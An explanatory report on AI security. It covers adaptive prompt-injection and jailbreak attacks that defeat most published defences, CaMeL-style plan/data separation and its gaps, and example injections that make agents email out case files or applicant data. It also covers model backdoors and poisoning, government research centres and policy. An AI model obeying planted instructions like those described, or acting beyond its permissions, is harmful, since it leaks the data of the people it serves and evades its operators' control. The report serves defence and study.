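*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised it, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

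The table below shows seven of the defences on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The standard attack is a fixed text that comes with AgentDojo. In the adaptive attack, a program could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
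| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96%. StruQ, which combines training with special markers around the data, failed in every case they tried. Data Sentinel's inventors had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack got past it every time. The remaining two defend against jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised system prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method.

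The standard attack gets one fixed text per scenario, whereas the adaptive attack counts as a success if any of up to 800 queries works, so some of the increase between the last two columns of the table comes from repetition. The stronger filters slowed the adaptive attack. In scenarios where it eventually succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. The attacking program also received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a claimant posting letters to the office would never see.

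In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who learns only how often an attack succeeded and has six rounds to improve the attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% under the standard attack to 28.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6%. The first result shows that PIGuard's original score of zero was misleading, but a buyer can't assume that every defence will fail nine times in ten against every attacker.

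People were better attackers than the program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This comparison favours the participants because hundreds of them worked in parallel, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

How the user words a request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify the action and all its details with requests that let the text the agent reads determine the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the first kind and 54.2% on the second. When a user tells the agent to do whatever a document requires, an attacker can present a hostile action as an ordinary task, and a filter that looks for instructions has little to find.

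Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise, as earlier research on image classification had found. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. They left out defences that plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against them.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

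CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is the best-known defence of this kind. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools.

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to find Jane Smith's email address in her latest letter and send her a change-of-address form. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

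1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the letter. The privileged model does not see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns an email address. The interpreter stores this as a value for the program to use.
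4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the letter, it gets the letter's untrusted label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels. It may allow the email, refuse it, or ask the clerk to approve it.

The plan might look like this:

```
letter = latest_letter("Jane Smith")
address = quarantined_model("Find her email address", letter)
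form = get_form("change of address")
send_email(address, form)
```

If the letter contains an instruction to email out the whole case archive, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine, but it has no email tool and can't add a line to the program. The worst it can do is return a false value. Willison's original design had no protection against false values. A malicious letter could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model's plan, though sound, would then send the document there. CaMeL's labels are meant to stop this by letting the policy require approval for any address that came from untrusted text.

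*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds however cleverly the attacker words the letter. Like the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection, the defence works without anyone having to recognise the attack.

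### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

CaMeL's guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the truth of what it writes. If the clerk asks for a summary and the letter causes the quarantined model to report that all the documents are in order, CaMeL will deliver a false summary, because no tool call has gone wrong.

CaMeL also needs a request it can plan for. "Send Jane Smith the form" works well, but "deal with this letter" doesn't, because the right action depends on text that the privileged model must not read. The designer could write a plan with a branch for each common type of letter, but a hostile letter could then trigger any of those branches, so the designer would have to make sure each one is safe.

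Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If a policy lets the assistant email any address, the assistant could send the clerk's form, or something more sensitive, to whatever address the letter gives. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as error handling, make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows. For example, an outsider who can tell that a program stopped early may be able to infer something about the private data that stopped it.

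Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59, though its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an obvious interest in the result. Ma and colleagues, some of whom have also built a competing defence, found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, describe the reduction in earlier tests as comparatively modest.

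Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of model, since the privileged model must write a correct program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the penalty from using their extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable. That is encouraging for buyers of the newest models, but better programming can't help when the plan depends on the letter's contents.

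### Later designs

Organisations increasingly divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically hold for the combined system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. One agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

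Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent individually was nearly sufficient against that benchmark's attacks, but it did not stop the job-applicant attack, which targeted the gap between agents.

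Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks its policies one tool call at a time, while the program is running. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the whole plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. A security team could require, for instance, that no plan disconnect a computer from the network without prior approval. If a path breaks this rule, the software shows the planner where, and the planner can try again. The check assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

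CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that one such system's plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's output. An attacker who controls what is on the screen can't add an action to such a plan, but may have many opportunities to make the agent take the wrong branch.

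Other designs give a weaker guarantee but leave the agent more useful. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit a policy derived from the user's request, and ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can be traced to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, neither lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by more than 7 percentage points, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on any type of request. Some of the same researchers built ROPE, a competing defence, so an independent test would be worth having.

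### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Least privilege is the long-standing security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. It is useful against prompt injection because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

Suppose that the benefits office receives 200 hostile letters in a year, and that 2% of them make the model request an email that sends somebody's case file to the attacker. The attack success rate, measured at the model, is 2% whatever the office allows the assistant to do. The losses are very different:

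| The assistant's permission | Hostile requests from the model | Case files lost |
|---|---|---|
| May email anyone | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 4 |
| May email anyone if a clerk approves, and clerks stop half of the hostile requests | 4 | 2 |
| May not send email | 4 | 0 |

If a model has permission to email anyone and faces 200 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance of losing at least one file during the year is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. A better model that cut the success rate to 1% would still lose two files in an average year. Without the permission, no file would leave by email, even if the success rate doubled. The attacks could still do harm, because the four responses hijacked in an average year at the 2% rate could contain false summaries.

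The office bought the assistant partly to answer letters, so it may not want to give up email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that an injected prompt can make any system that allows email send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The office might reduce this risk by letting the assistant write only to the address already on a claimant's file and search only the file of the person whose letter it is answering. A hostile claimant could then obtain only her own records, although a foreign intelligence service writing in somebody else's name might still obtain that person's records.

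Eleven researchers from companies and universities made a similar argument about whole systems. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their recommendation that designers deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Vendors sell assistants as general tools, but an office that handles a few standard types of letter may lose little by restricting its agent in this way.

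### Asking a person first

Many designs, including CaMeL, leave the difficult cases to a human reviewer. The second row of the table uses an invented figure of half for the share of hostile requests that clerks would stop. The real share could be much higher or lower.

The CaMeL paper warns of "user fatigue", in which people who see too many requests begin to approve everything. If the assistant sends 100 replies on each of 250 working days, its clerks will see 25,000 requests in a year, four of them hostile. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, as an example of how even careful people slip. That anecdote concerns a related problem and does not measure how well clerks review an agent's requests. The Brazilian court cases show that people sometimes catch hidden instructions, but not how often they miss them. An office could measure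 how often its clerks miss hostile requests by planting harmless test requests that should be refused among the real ones and counting how many are approved.

The reviewer also needs accurate information about the action. In most scenarios of the late-2025 competition, an attack succeeded only if it also hid the harmful action from the user, so a clerk who reads only the assistant's account of what it has done could miss it. An approval screen would be more useful if ordinary software, rather than the assistant, filled in the actual recipient and attachments. CaMeL's labels could also reduce the number of requests, since the system could ask for approval only when an address or a file came from an untrusted source.

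### What governments advise

CAISI used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 8 January, to ask the public for evidence on how to secure AI agents. CAISI's questions included how organisations can limit and monitor an agent's access, and NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments.

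While the comment period was still open, CAISI launched an initiative on standards for agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST was also seeking comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation. These matter for least privilege because if an assistant logs in with a clerk's account, the office can't easily give it fewer permissions than the clerk or tell its actions from the clerk's afterwards.

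In May, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement among commenters that agents face new security threats and that these threats are discouraging organisations from adopting agents. Most commenters thought that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting, and some wanted government guidance on how to adapt them. The comments came from people who chose to respond, many of whom presumably sell agents or security products, and they are not evidence that any particular defence works.

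On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued more specific advice in ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they are mainly for developers training or evaluating agents. The practices include least-privilege access and, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, strict lists of the network addresses an agent may contact. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls.

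Prompt injection is not the main concern of these practices. Under them, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and an attacker's planted text counts as an instruction. If a stranger's letter made the benefits assistant email out a case file, the office would have a security breach but probably not a control incident. A short list of permitted addresses would block that email whether or not an attacker had prompted it.

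## What government research centres do

Since 2023, the American and British governments have founded a small group of centres to study AI security, including the NIST and NSA teams that helped write the ten incident practices. The centres differ mainly in the evidence they can collect. Oak Ridge uses a supercomputer to search for attacks, the NSA has intelligence about foreign attackers, and the British and American institutes can test some models before their public release.

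### Oak Ridge's search for attacks

Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023. The center's partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security. Oak Ridge chose four initial research areas: AI for cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial intelligence (the analysis of maps and satellite images) and nuclear nonproliferation.

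Some of the centre's work is close to conventional security. ORNL described a summit where staff presented ways to influence a language model without access to its algorithm, and also polyglot files, which are valid as two file types at once. A filter might check such a file as one type and pass it to a program that opens it as the other. According to Inside Defense, the centre's experts considered poisoning of language models one of the most pressing risks in April 2024, but the tool that CAISER has described in most detail looks for jailbreaks.

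That tool is Photon, which Jamison (2026), in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, reported in March 2026. Its basis is DeepHyper, an Oak Ridge program for finding the best settings with which to train a neural network. Photon searches in a similar way for the settings that make an attack most effective. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes the process roughly as follows:

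1. Photon runs attacks from the published literature against a target model.
2. It refines the attacks that exploit a weakness in the model.
3. At the same time, it tries unfamiliar settings in search of other weaknesses.
4. The attacking programs share their results, so that all of them can switch to a method that works.
5. The search ends when Photon can't degrade the model's performance any further.

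The second and third steps compete for computing time. A search that only refined its best attacks could produce thousands of rewordings of a few tricks, and one that only explored new ones would waste most of its attempts.

Many such searches have a central manager that hands out work, and computers sit idle while they wait for it. Photon has no central manager, and it kept 1,920 of Frontier's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations) busy more than 95% of the time. That is about 5% of Frontier's GPUs, which number 37,632 according to ORNL Review's *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025).

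Photon can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour. At that rate it would need 30 hours to match the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's month-long competition of spring 2025. This speed is most useful for finding rare failures. Suppose that a jailbreak works once in 100,000 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^60,000 ≈ 45%

A person who made 900 attempts, about the average in the competition, would have a chance of less than 1%.

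The number of prompts measures effort, though, and Oak Ridge's announcement gives no success rates and doesn't name the models Photon attacked. Oak Ridge suggests that human red teams could need years to get similar results, but that is hard to assess without the results, especially since people beat an automated attacker when Nasr and colleagues compared the two. The stopping rule is also ambiguous, because when Photon stops finding new weaknesses, the model may have none left or Photon's methods may be unable to reach them.

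Even less is public about Lantern, CAISER's other named tool. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the centre's main web page, describes it only as an "interactive adversarial toolbox". The page also mentions a simulated computer network for testing AI-based cyber defences, work with a laboratory that has drones and vehicles, and research on models small enough to run on a microcontroller. It lists no papers or measurements. CAISER's staff may well have published results elsewhere, but a buyer cannot tell from the centre's own accounts of Photon and Lantern whether either tool finds more attacks than existing methods.

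### Four other centres

The NSA's centre protects national security systems, which are the government's most sensitive networks, and the companies that supply the military. NSA lists its tasks as countering vulnerabilities, working with industry and outside experts, and promoting good security practices. It can draw on the agency's intelligence about foreign attackers, but outsiders mostly see its advice. The centre's new name follows an executive order by President Trump to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order and how NASA is complying with it. The order is also why CAISI is now called CAISSI.

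Only two of the five areas of focus that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in March 2026 are clearly about AI security: supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The other three are encouraging the use of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China.

CAISI's main evidence comes from testing companies' models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can find out whether the model is able to help a hacker without refusals hiding the ability. Finding out how easily an attacker could get past the safeguards requires a separate evaluation of a version that still has them in full.

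The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with more money. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that it had about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. Its red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The institute reports such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and then reports back.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The British institute's budget is therefore about $80 million a year, so the £360 million presumably covers several years. For comparison, the three SABER contracts with BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and Kitware are worth up to $12.6 million in total.

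The British government also launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024. Plexal, one of its partners, lists the others as Oxford University, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast, two government departments and the intelligence agencies. LASR's public description emphasises research partnerships and helping companies develop AI security products, test them in realistic settings and sell them. LASR funds no obvious equivalent of CAISI's model evaluations.

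The table below compares the five centres. A dash means that the centre's public description gives no figure.

| Centre | Main task | Main kind of evidence | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISER | Finding vulnerabilities in AI systems | Automated attacks and realistic test ranges | – |
| NSA centre | Protecting national security systems and military suppliers | Intelligence about attackers | – |
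| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Testing commercial models and working with industry | Evaluations before and after release | $10 million a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Studying severe risks from advanced AI | Red-teaming and other model tests | £360 million in total; about 100 staff |
| LASR | AI security research and new products | Academic research and product trials | – |

### What NSPM-11 orders

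On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gives American national security agencies common instructions on their use of AI. It defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. This protection must cover every layer of the technology, including chips, data centres, training data, models and finished applications.

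This definition is broader than adversarial machine learning because it also covers a break-in at a data centre. It is less clear whether it covers misuse, the fourth attacker goal in NIST's taxonomy. If the dishonest clerk gets the benefits assistant to help with a fraud, the assistant has leaked nothing and is still available. An agency could call this a loss of integrity, but that would be broader than the word's usual meaning.

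The main orders on security had deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

| Task | Who is responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for secure computing facilities, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming and shared threat intelligence | The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | 3 October |
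| A strategy and guidance setting baseline security practices | The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The same three | 3 October |

A test range lets agencies attack an AI system under realistic conditions without endangering the live one. The memorandum requires only a plan for the range, and building it depends on funding from Congress. The range matters because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out, the value of a standard depends on the means of verifying it.

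It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines. They had to submit the baseline practices and test methods to White House officials before publishing them, and some of the methods may be classified, so they could have met the October deadline without the public seeing anything. The ten incident practices of 16 October are mainly for AI developers, so they are not the baseline that NSPM-11 ordered.

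The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the newest models quickly. The test methods were due on the same day but still had to go through review, so an agency could have faster purchasing rules in place before it had a standard way to test the models.

### AI Forge

NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust and controllable. Much of that research may come through AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with CAISI as a close partner. DARPA's official page for the programme, *AI Forge*, describes a forum of universities, companies and government agencies that will choose and fund university-led research projects. A non-profit organisation will run the forum.

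The programme began with three subjects: interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping a system within its operator's intentions) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working properly under deliberate attack). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, argues that companies underfund problems specific to national security because solving them brings no quick profit. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep learning while an enemy feeds it false data, but less so for prompt injection, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell agents that need protection from it and have published research on it.

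The guide sets out five research challenges in adversarial robustness: poisoned training data, attackers who adapt over many interactions, groups of agents partly controlled by an enemy, systems that keep learning after deployment, and trustworthy measurement of robustness. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the internet, so it asks researchers to assume that some poisoned data gets in and to find ways to limit its influence.

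A simple voting scheme shows what such a limit could look like. Suppose a developer divides a set of scanned letters into 101 parts, using a rule that assigns each letter by its own content, and trains a separate mail sorter on each part. The 101 sorters then vote on every new letter. Because each poisoned letter enters only one part, it can change at most one vote. If 70 sorters classify a new letter as forged and 31 classify it as genuine, an attacker with 19 poisoned letters can at best reduce the vote to 51 against 50, so the answer stays the same even if the developer doesn't know which letters are poisoned.

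To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a developer using this scheme would need at least 501 models, all of which agreed before the attack. That might be possible for small classifiers but is impractical for large language models, so a limit that takes less computation to establish would be valuable.

AI Forge has produced little so far because it is new. In August 2026, GovSignals' web page *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, and GovSignals has since posted a second list. The new list adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system. It also reduces the five challenges in adversarial robustness to two, one on adaptive adversaries and the other on keeping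 systems secure and available after an attack has partly succeeded.

### What governments can add

Hidden tests are one thing governments can do well. A developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it, which is why TrojAI kept its test models secret. Scale AI and CAISI built a set of 600 questions to measure how models handle potentially dangerous chemistry. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI's Max Fenkell said the data had to be new to the models for the results to be trustworthy. A hidden set of prompt injections would have the same advantage over reusing last year's attacks.

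Companies can also keep tests secret, but a government has the advantage that it doesn't sell any of the models and can give them all the same test. Keeping the test hidden is harder when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer then receives every question. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, which could solve this problem if the developer lets the model run on government machines.

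Large computers are a less distinctive asset. Frontier gives CAISER far more computing power than most university groups could afford, but the biggest AI companies have plenty of their own. Photon's speed also depends on how fast the target model responds, so Oak Ridge could generate 60,000 prompts an hour and still have to wait for replies from a model that runs only on its developer's servers. AI Forge may help more researchers, since DARPA promises university teams access to large computers and leading models.

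Neither companies nor universities can easily replace classified intelligence. A laboratory can show that a sticker or a planted document would work as an attack, but it can't find out whether a foreign military intends to use one. Intelligence could reduce the uncertainty that DARPA admits about battlefield systems and help defenders decide which threat models to test first. But outsiders have to take it on trust. The NSA states on its page that adversaries are using and testing tools against AI systems but gives no examples.

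Governments can also pay for long projects that companies have no obvious commercial reason to take on. TrojAI, for example, spent years building thousands of models for testing detectors. But the technology can change before a long programme ends, as it did when large language models arrived partway through TrojAI. AI Forge revises its list of challenges every six months, which should help it avoid this problem, though a research team may struggle to finish difficult work before its challenge is removed.

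### Secrecy, politics and access

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The British institute keeps much of its research private but still publishes some of it. According to the Associated Press, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

CAISI still publishes guidance. On 24 November, NIST asked for public comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance on methods helps other testers, but an office choosing between two assistants needs results for named models. CAISI could publish an attack success rate, the number of attempts and a description of the attacker without revealing the attacks.

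The centre's position in government is also unstable. It has changed its name twice. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften findings that the technology industry dislikes, while others hope that it will bring more money and influence. Either is possible, but buyers would have less reason to trust the centre's tests if it needed political approval to publish the results.

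A change of president could also disrupt the work. NSPM-11 replaced an earlier memorandum, and a later president could replace it too. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that Congress write NSPM-11's main elements into law.

The testing institutes also depend on the companies they test. The British institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't receive information about how developers train leading models. They can still test for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because these tests only require sending text to the model. Finding a backdoor is much harder. They can't search for poisoned examples without the training data, and they can't use weight analysis or most forms of trigger inversion unless the developer shares the weights. A clean result is therefore better evidence that a model resists prompt injection than that nobody tampered with its training.

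The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to do all the work the government needs on advanced AI, and proposes a new national laboratory. The evidence supports its claim about existing institutions, at least for security. Oak Ridge has the computing power, the NSA has the intelligence, and CAISI has access to companies' models but little money. Closer cooperation among them might achieve some of the benefits of a new laboratory sooner. Other agencies already take part in CAISI's evaluations through a task force it runs, and Oak Ridge could run Photon against a model that CAISI was testing if the developer consented.

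## Whether AI security is a field of its own

Begoli's claim that Oak Ridge was "defining a new field" could mean that attacks on AI systems are new problems, that stopping them takes methods cybersecurity lacks, or that the work needs its own institutions, training and funding. Each of these claims can be true without the next, though people on both sides of the argument tend to treat them as one.

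New attacks on AI systems don't always need new defenses. Poisoning web-scale image datasets is a new kind of attack, but an obvious protection against one form of it, split-view poisoning, is the cryptographic hash, which is decades older than the datasets. A letter that makes a benefits office's AI assistant email out a case file is also a new kind of attack, and the office could stop it by removing the assistant's permission to send email.

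New methods don't always need new institutions. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a classifier that no conventional security tool provides, and machine learning researchers developed it as part of their ordinary work. But a government might reasonably fund a separate centre even for old problems and methods if existing departments were neglecting them.

### Begoli's argument

Begoli explained his reasons at a press briefing in April 2024 with Amir Sadovnik, research lead of Oak Ridge's centre. According to a transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2024), the idea grew out of a project for the Department of Veterans Affairs that began in about 2016. Oak Ridge held the health records of about 24 million veterans, which its researchers analysed with machine learning to study cancer, heart disease and suicide prevention. They ran into two questions that nobody could answer properly.

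One question was whether the laboratory could safely give a finished model to other researchers. An outsider might use model inversion to recover private information from it, so the laboratory didn't share its models. The other question concerned models from elsewhere. Researchers commonly downloaded a model from a source such as a medical school and applied it to the veterans' records, and its output could affect whether a patient had surgery. The researchers could measure the model's accuracy, but they couldn't tell whether somebody had deliberately trained it to be wrong in certain cases. In Begoli's example, the usual test of a face recognition system shows whether it recognises Edmon as Edmon, but not whether someone has built it to mistake him for Amir when it suits them.

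Ordinary security checks miss problems like these. A hospital could confirm that a model file came from the right supplier and that nobody had altered it on the way, but the model would still pass both checks if the supplier had planted a backdoor in it.

Sadovnik gave four reasons why modern AI creates new threats. Models need more data than their developers own or control. Nobody fully understands how their billions of parameters work together. They can generate convincing text, images and malware. They may also become intelligent enough that keeping them in line with people's wishes is a problem in itself. Only the dependence on data and the lack of understanding make a model easier to attack. Malware and deepfakes use AI to attack other people, and the last reason belongs to AI safety, which Sadovnik said was not the centre's main focus. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Lab Officials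 Highlight Importance of AI Security*, he nevertheless described a field that covers both protecting AI and being "secure from what AI can be doing". It is hard to see this as one discipline, because someone who can find backdoors in image classifiers has no particular expertise in malware.

Begoli also argued from the history of the internet, saying that twenty years earlier everybody had rushed to connect everything and few people had worried that somebody might invent ransomware. He told ORNL Review that a computer connected to the internet now comes under attack within minutes, but that AI is "not there yet". His comparison is a strong argument for starting early but a weaker one for starting a new field, since the people who learned from the internet's mistakes mostly work in cybersecurity.

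Begoli overstated the case when he said at the briefing that nobody was "truly systematically looking" at these problems. TrojAI and GARD both dated from 2019, and researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial machine learning. At a summit, according to ORNL, he spoke more modestly of "bridging" AI and cybersecurity research. That fits the evidence better, though he still called the result a new field of science.

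### What cybersecurity's methods lack

When a web form is open to SQL injection, a programmer can find and replace the faulty line, send out an update and confirm that the attack no longer works. A backdoor in a model can't be fixed this way, because the behaviour comes from many weights that also do other things. In TrojAI's December 2024 results, the best attempt to repair language models left triggers working 66% of the time. Retraining can also change the model's other behaviour, so the developer has to test everything again.

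A cybersecurity specialist might reply that defenders often have to contain flaws they can't patch. A hospital that depends on a scanner with obsolete software can put it on an isolated network, and the benefits office can similarly restrict what its assistant is allowed to do. But removing permissions can't protect the mail sorter, because its only job is to decide whether a letter is forged, and a wrong decision is itself the harm.

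Prompt injection supports the case for new methods on different grounds, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Conventional security has no equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, but it has long dealt with a similar weakness in people. A clerk may follow the instructions in a forged letter from the director, and no technical device can prevent her from understanding them. Offices therefore limit what one clerk can do alone and require a second signature for large payments. CaMeL, which comes closest to a guarantee against prompt injection, similarly depends on separating privileges and tracking where information came from.

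The comparison with clerks has limits. If a model can be downloaded, an attacker can try a thousand letters on a copy before sending one, which is impossible with a clerk. Offices that use the same model may also all be vulnerable to the same attack, whereas their clerks would not all fall for the same sentence.

A further argument for new methods is that a model's security can usually only be estimated statistically. Probability is not new in security, but the chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN in three tries is at most three in a million, however skilled the attacker. The success rate of attacks on a model has no such limit. Against Gemini 4 Argon, for example, it rose from 0% to 13% when Kurakin and colleagues used a better attacker.

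Most ordinary software has no proof of security either. Testers attack it and fix what they find. In fuzzing, a common method that Barton Miller began in 1988, they feed a program random inputs until something breaks. A clean result doesn't prove that the program is secure, but when an input causes a crash, a programmer can usually trace the cause and fix it for every input that would have set it off. A successful attack on a model rarely reveals a cause that anyone can remove this way, so testers learn less from it.

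The case for new methods is therefore strongest for evasion attacks and backdoors in classifiers, where the harm comes from the model's answer itself. It is weaker for agents, even though they have caused more alarm, because an agent does much of its harm through tools that existing security methods can restrict.

### The case for staying within cybersecurity

Many attacks on AI systems exploit ordinary security failures, such as the badly configured access token that let an attacker put a destructive instruction into Amazon Q Developer. If most damage happens this way, an office would gain more from managing its passwords, permissions and suppliers than from hiring a specialist in adversarial examples.

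Nobody has reliable figures on how much damage happens this way. The lawyers who hid instructions in Brazilian court filings didn't need a stolen token or faulty permission, because a court has to accept filings and an AI assistant has to read them. Attacks through conventional weaknesses may be overrepresented among known cases, since security teams already know how to look for them. A backdoor that changes only a few answers might never be detected or counted.

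NSA holds that AI security extends existing cybersecurity practices for secure software, and its AI centre sits inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Its list of what needs protection includes training data, training frameworks, models and their abilities. Existing practices cover much of this list. Access controls can keep intruders away from a training set, for example, and records can show who changed it, but neither can show whether a document that arrived by an approved route is poisoned. NSA may well be right about what most of its suppliers need to do first, but its description of AI security leaves this research problem unsolved.

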